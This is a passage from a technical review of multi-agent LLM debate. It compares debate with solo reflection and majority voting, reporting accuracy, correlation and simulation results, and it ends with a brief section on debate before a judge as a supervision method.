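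Zhu and colleagues also tried starting debates with more varied answers, by sampling ten and keeping five that were as different as possible. For Qwen, this raised the chance of having at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. But it can also make the starting panel less accurate. If nine of the ten answers are right, for example, the method always keeps the wrong one, so only four of the five starting answers are right.

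### Debating compared with reflecting alone

A model that debates gets to reconsider its answer, which could help even if it learned nothing from the other debaters. *Who Convinced Whom?* separates the effect of reconsidering from the effect of reading others' responses. For three rounds, three copies of a model either read one another's responses or, as a control, reconsider their own answers without seeing the others'.

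Debate improved on the accuracy of the first vote by only 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, which could be chance. These figures exclude questions on which any copy failed to give a readable answer. Including those questions makes debate look about three points better than the first vote, because most unreadable answers came in the first round.

The effect on correlation was much larger. The paper reports effective numbers of voters, which convert to the following values of ρ:

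| After three rounds | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, reflecting alone | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| ρ, debating | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Extra unanimous wrong answers in debate | 3.1 points | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |

All three Llama copies agreed on a wrong answer on 19.2% of questions after debate and 11.8% after reflection. When the first majority was wrong, all three copies gave that same wrong answer after debate 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. After reflection, they did so 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

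The belief model in *Debate or Vote* can't produce this much convergence. With three debaters, three rounds of its updates reduce 1 − ρ by at most 41%, even if the debaters start with almost no weight on any answer. From the correlations in the reflection row, ρ would rise to at most 0.79, 0.66 and 0.81. The model may therefore be roughly right about average accuracy but greatly underestimate how much debaters copy one another.

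More rounds of debate didn't restore any independence. *Who Convinced Whom?* ran some debates for twelve rounds and looked at questions on which the copies had disagreed at first. The correlation ended between 0.90 and 0.97 with debate, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 with reflection.

Debaters often changed their answers before writing anything. When the experimenters forced Qwen to answer right after it had read the others' responses, 65% of the answers it would eventually change had already changed to their final version. The figure for reflection was 22%. The others' reasoning had about twice as much influence as their answers alone, so a simulation in which debaters see only votes leaves out most of the influence on real debaters.

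### When debate does worse than reflection

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave ten copies of a model three rounds on hard versions of a math test and a science and logic test. They tested debate, reflection, and a control in which each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems.

| Majority accuracy | Debate | Reflection | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
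| Ministral-3-8B, math | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science and logic | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate scored below reflection in every row and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. On the math test, 70% of Ministral's right answers became wrong after it read the other copies' responses, compared with 15% on the other test. But Bertalanič and Fortuna had raised the response limit on the other test from 350 to 1,024 tokens because the shorter limit caused severe formatting failures, especially for Ministral. The math test kept the shorter limit, so the limit, rather than the other copies' arguments, may explain part of Ministral's collapse there.

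They describe Qwen's individual changes as constructive, because a wrong answer was more likely to become right than a right answer was to become wrong. They blame the final vote for the poor results. This doesn't follow, because the two rates apply to different numbers of answers. If a right answer becomes wrong with probability v and a wrong one becomes right with probability r, the new accuracy is

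p(1−v) + (1−p)r,

which is higher than p only if p is below r/(r+v). For Qwen on the science and logic test, v was 0.129 and r was 0.189, so the break-even accuracy is 59%. If 70% of the copies start out right, those rates lower accuracy to 66.6%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that debate made a model's stated confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right. If this holds generally, weighting votes by confidence becomes less useful in later rounds unless training prevents this decline.

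### Shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain why agreement can be so persuasive. In their model, a debater infers which underlying idea, or "concept", best explains the question and the responses it has read. The probability it gives to a concept θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response n | θ).

The debater treats responses from similar models as independent evidence, even though they are correlated. If each response is twice as likely under a mistaken concept as under the correct one, ten responses multiply the odds of the mistaken concept by 1,024. Log-odds weights lead to the same error when voters are correlated.

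They prove that, as the number of similar responses grows, a debater's next answer comes to depend on the concept behind those responses and on nothing else it has read. They also show that the debaters' average accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more of them share a misconception. Discussion therefore can't be relied on to remove an error that most of the panel started with. This doesn't show that debate is worse than voting, since an immediate vote would also be less accurate if more voters shared a misconception.

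### Logic puzzles where debate helped

Wu and colleagues found much larger gains than the other studies. Their agents solved puzzles by working out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. Three agents, usually different models, discussed one character at a time, and each could then revise its answer for that character.

| Puzzle size | Group fully right before | Group fully right after | Average agent before | Average agent after |
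|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 characters | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 characters | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

None of the six experiments had agents go through the characters one by one without talking, so we don't know how much of the gain came from discussion. A separate model, such as GPT-5, also broke ties in the group's answer, but this can't explain why the average agent improved.

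Still, debate may well help more here than on the other tests. A debater can check whether a proposed solution contradicts a character's statement, so a good argument for the right answer has an advantage it may lack on a medical question. The stronger models made some use of this check. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was in a wrong majority, it switched to the right answer 34% of the time. In one of the mixed teams, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time. Agents in a right majority almost always kept their answer.

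### Adding discussion to a simulation

An experimenter can draw the first votes with any of the static generators and then let the debaters revise them.

```
for each question:
    votes[0] = first votes from a static generator
    for round t = 1..T:
        for each debater i:
            votes[t][i] = update(own vote and others' votes in round t-1,
                                 random draw)

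for each round t = 0..T:
    measure accuracy, pairwise correlation and
        how often 0, 1, ..., n debaters are right
    apply every aggregation rule to votes[t]

repeat with an update that ignores the other debaters
```

All debaters update at once, as in most of the experiments above. The final line is the equivalent of reflecting alone.

Take three debaters with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, drawn from the beta-binomial generator. After the first vote, each debater adopts the majority's answer with probability c = 0.3 and otherwise keeps its own. Out of 1,000 questions, we expect:

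| Debaters right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First votes | 95 | 173 | 268 | 464 |
| After one round | 147 | 121 | 188 | 544 |

Only the dissenter in a two-to-one split can change its vote. It switches 30% of the time whether the majority is right or wrong, so the vote becomes unanimous on 80 of the 268 questions where the majority is right and 52 of the 173 where it is wrong.

The new accuracy is p + c(M − p), because each debater moves part of the way toward the majority's accuracy. Each round also multiplies the share of disagreeing pairs by 1 − c. These two facts give the correlation after any number of rounds:

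| | First votes | One round | Three rounds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each debater | 0.700 | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| Pairwise correlation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All three wrong | 9.5% | 14.7% | 20.9% | 26.8% |
| Majority accuracy | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 |

This simple rule reproduces much of what *Who Convinced Whom?* found: little change in majority accuracy, a large rise in correlation and more unanimous wrong answers. The effective number of voters falls from 1.88 to 1.20 in three rounds only because the debaters move to the answer that the vote would have chosen anyway. A low effective number after a debate therefore doesn't mean that the final vote has become less accurate.

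Discussion makes the panel's level of agreement a worse guide to whether its answer is right. When the first vote is unanimous, the answer is right 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a two-to-one majority. After one round of discussion, a unanimous answer is right 79% of the time. With unlimited rounds, the panel always becomes unanimous, and its answer is right 73% of the time. The first votes are therefore worth keeping as a sign of how far to trust the answer.

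A static generator that uses the p and ρ measured after the discussion doesn't fully replace simulating the rounds. With an accuracy of 0.709 and a correlation of 0.50, the beta-binomial predicts a majority accuracy of 0.724, while the simulation gives 0.732. They differ because copying the majority changes the distribution's shape.

The results also depend on how debaters update their answers. *Debate or Vote* tested a version in which debaters adopt the majority's answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise generate a new one. Suppose simulated debaters draw their new answers independently with the question's original success rate. After one round, accuracy is again 0.709, but the correlation is only 0.38 and majority accuracy rises slightly, to 0.735. The gain comes from combining new answers with the first majority and doesn't require any debater to argue well. In the real test with Qwen,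 this rule raised the average after two rounds of debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the immediate vote's 76.9%.

To represent persuasive arguments, the experimenter has to give the right answer an advantage. Suppose that, in addition to the first rule, each member of a wrong two-to-one majority switches to the right answer with some probability. If that probability is 34%, as Wu and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one round raises majority accuracy from 0.732 to 0.807. With Flash-Lite's 4%, accuracy reaches only 0.740. The simulation can show how large the advantage must be for discussion to be worthwhile, but not which figure is realistic for a new panel or task.

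### Debate before a judge

"Debate" can also mean a method of supervising AI systems that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides who is right. The debaters' positions aren't votes. If the experimenter randomly assigns the two debaters to opposite sides of a yes/no question, exactly one of them is always right. Each then has an accuracy of 0.5, their correlation is −1, and a majority vote always ties.

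The martingale result doesn't apply either, because the debaters keep their assigned sides. The relevant measure is the judge's accuracy, compared with that of a judge who answers without hearing the debate. Discussion must still favor the truth, because the debate helps the judge only if the right side is usually easier to argue convincingly. If the judge and the debater on the wrong side share a misconception, it could make that debater more persuasive.

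If several judges vote, the same points about accuracy and correlation apply to them. Judges who read the same transcript share an influence, much like voters who follow the same opinion leader, so a large panel may do no better than a small one. Giving each judge a separate debate on the same question might reduce the correlation, but not if the wrong side is easier to argue in every debate.
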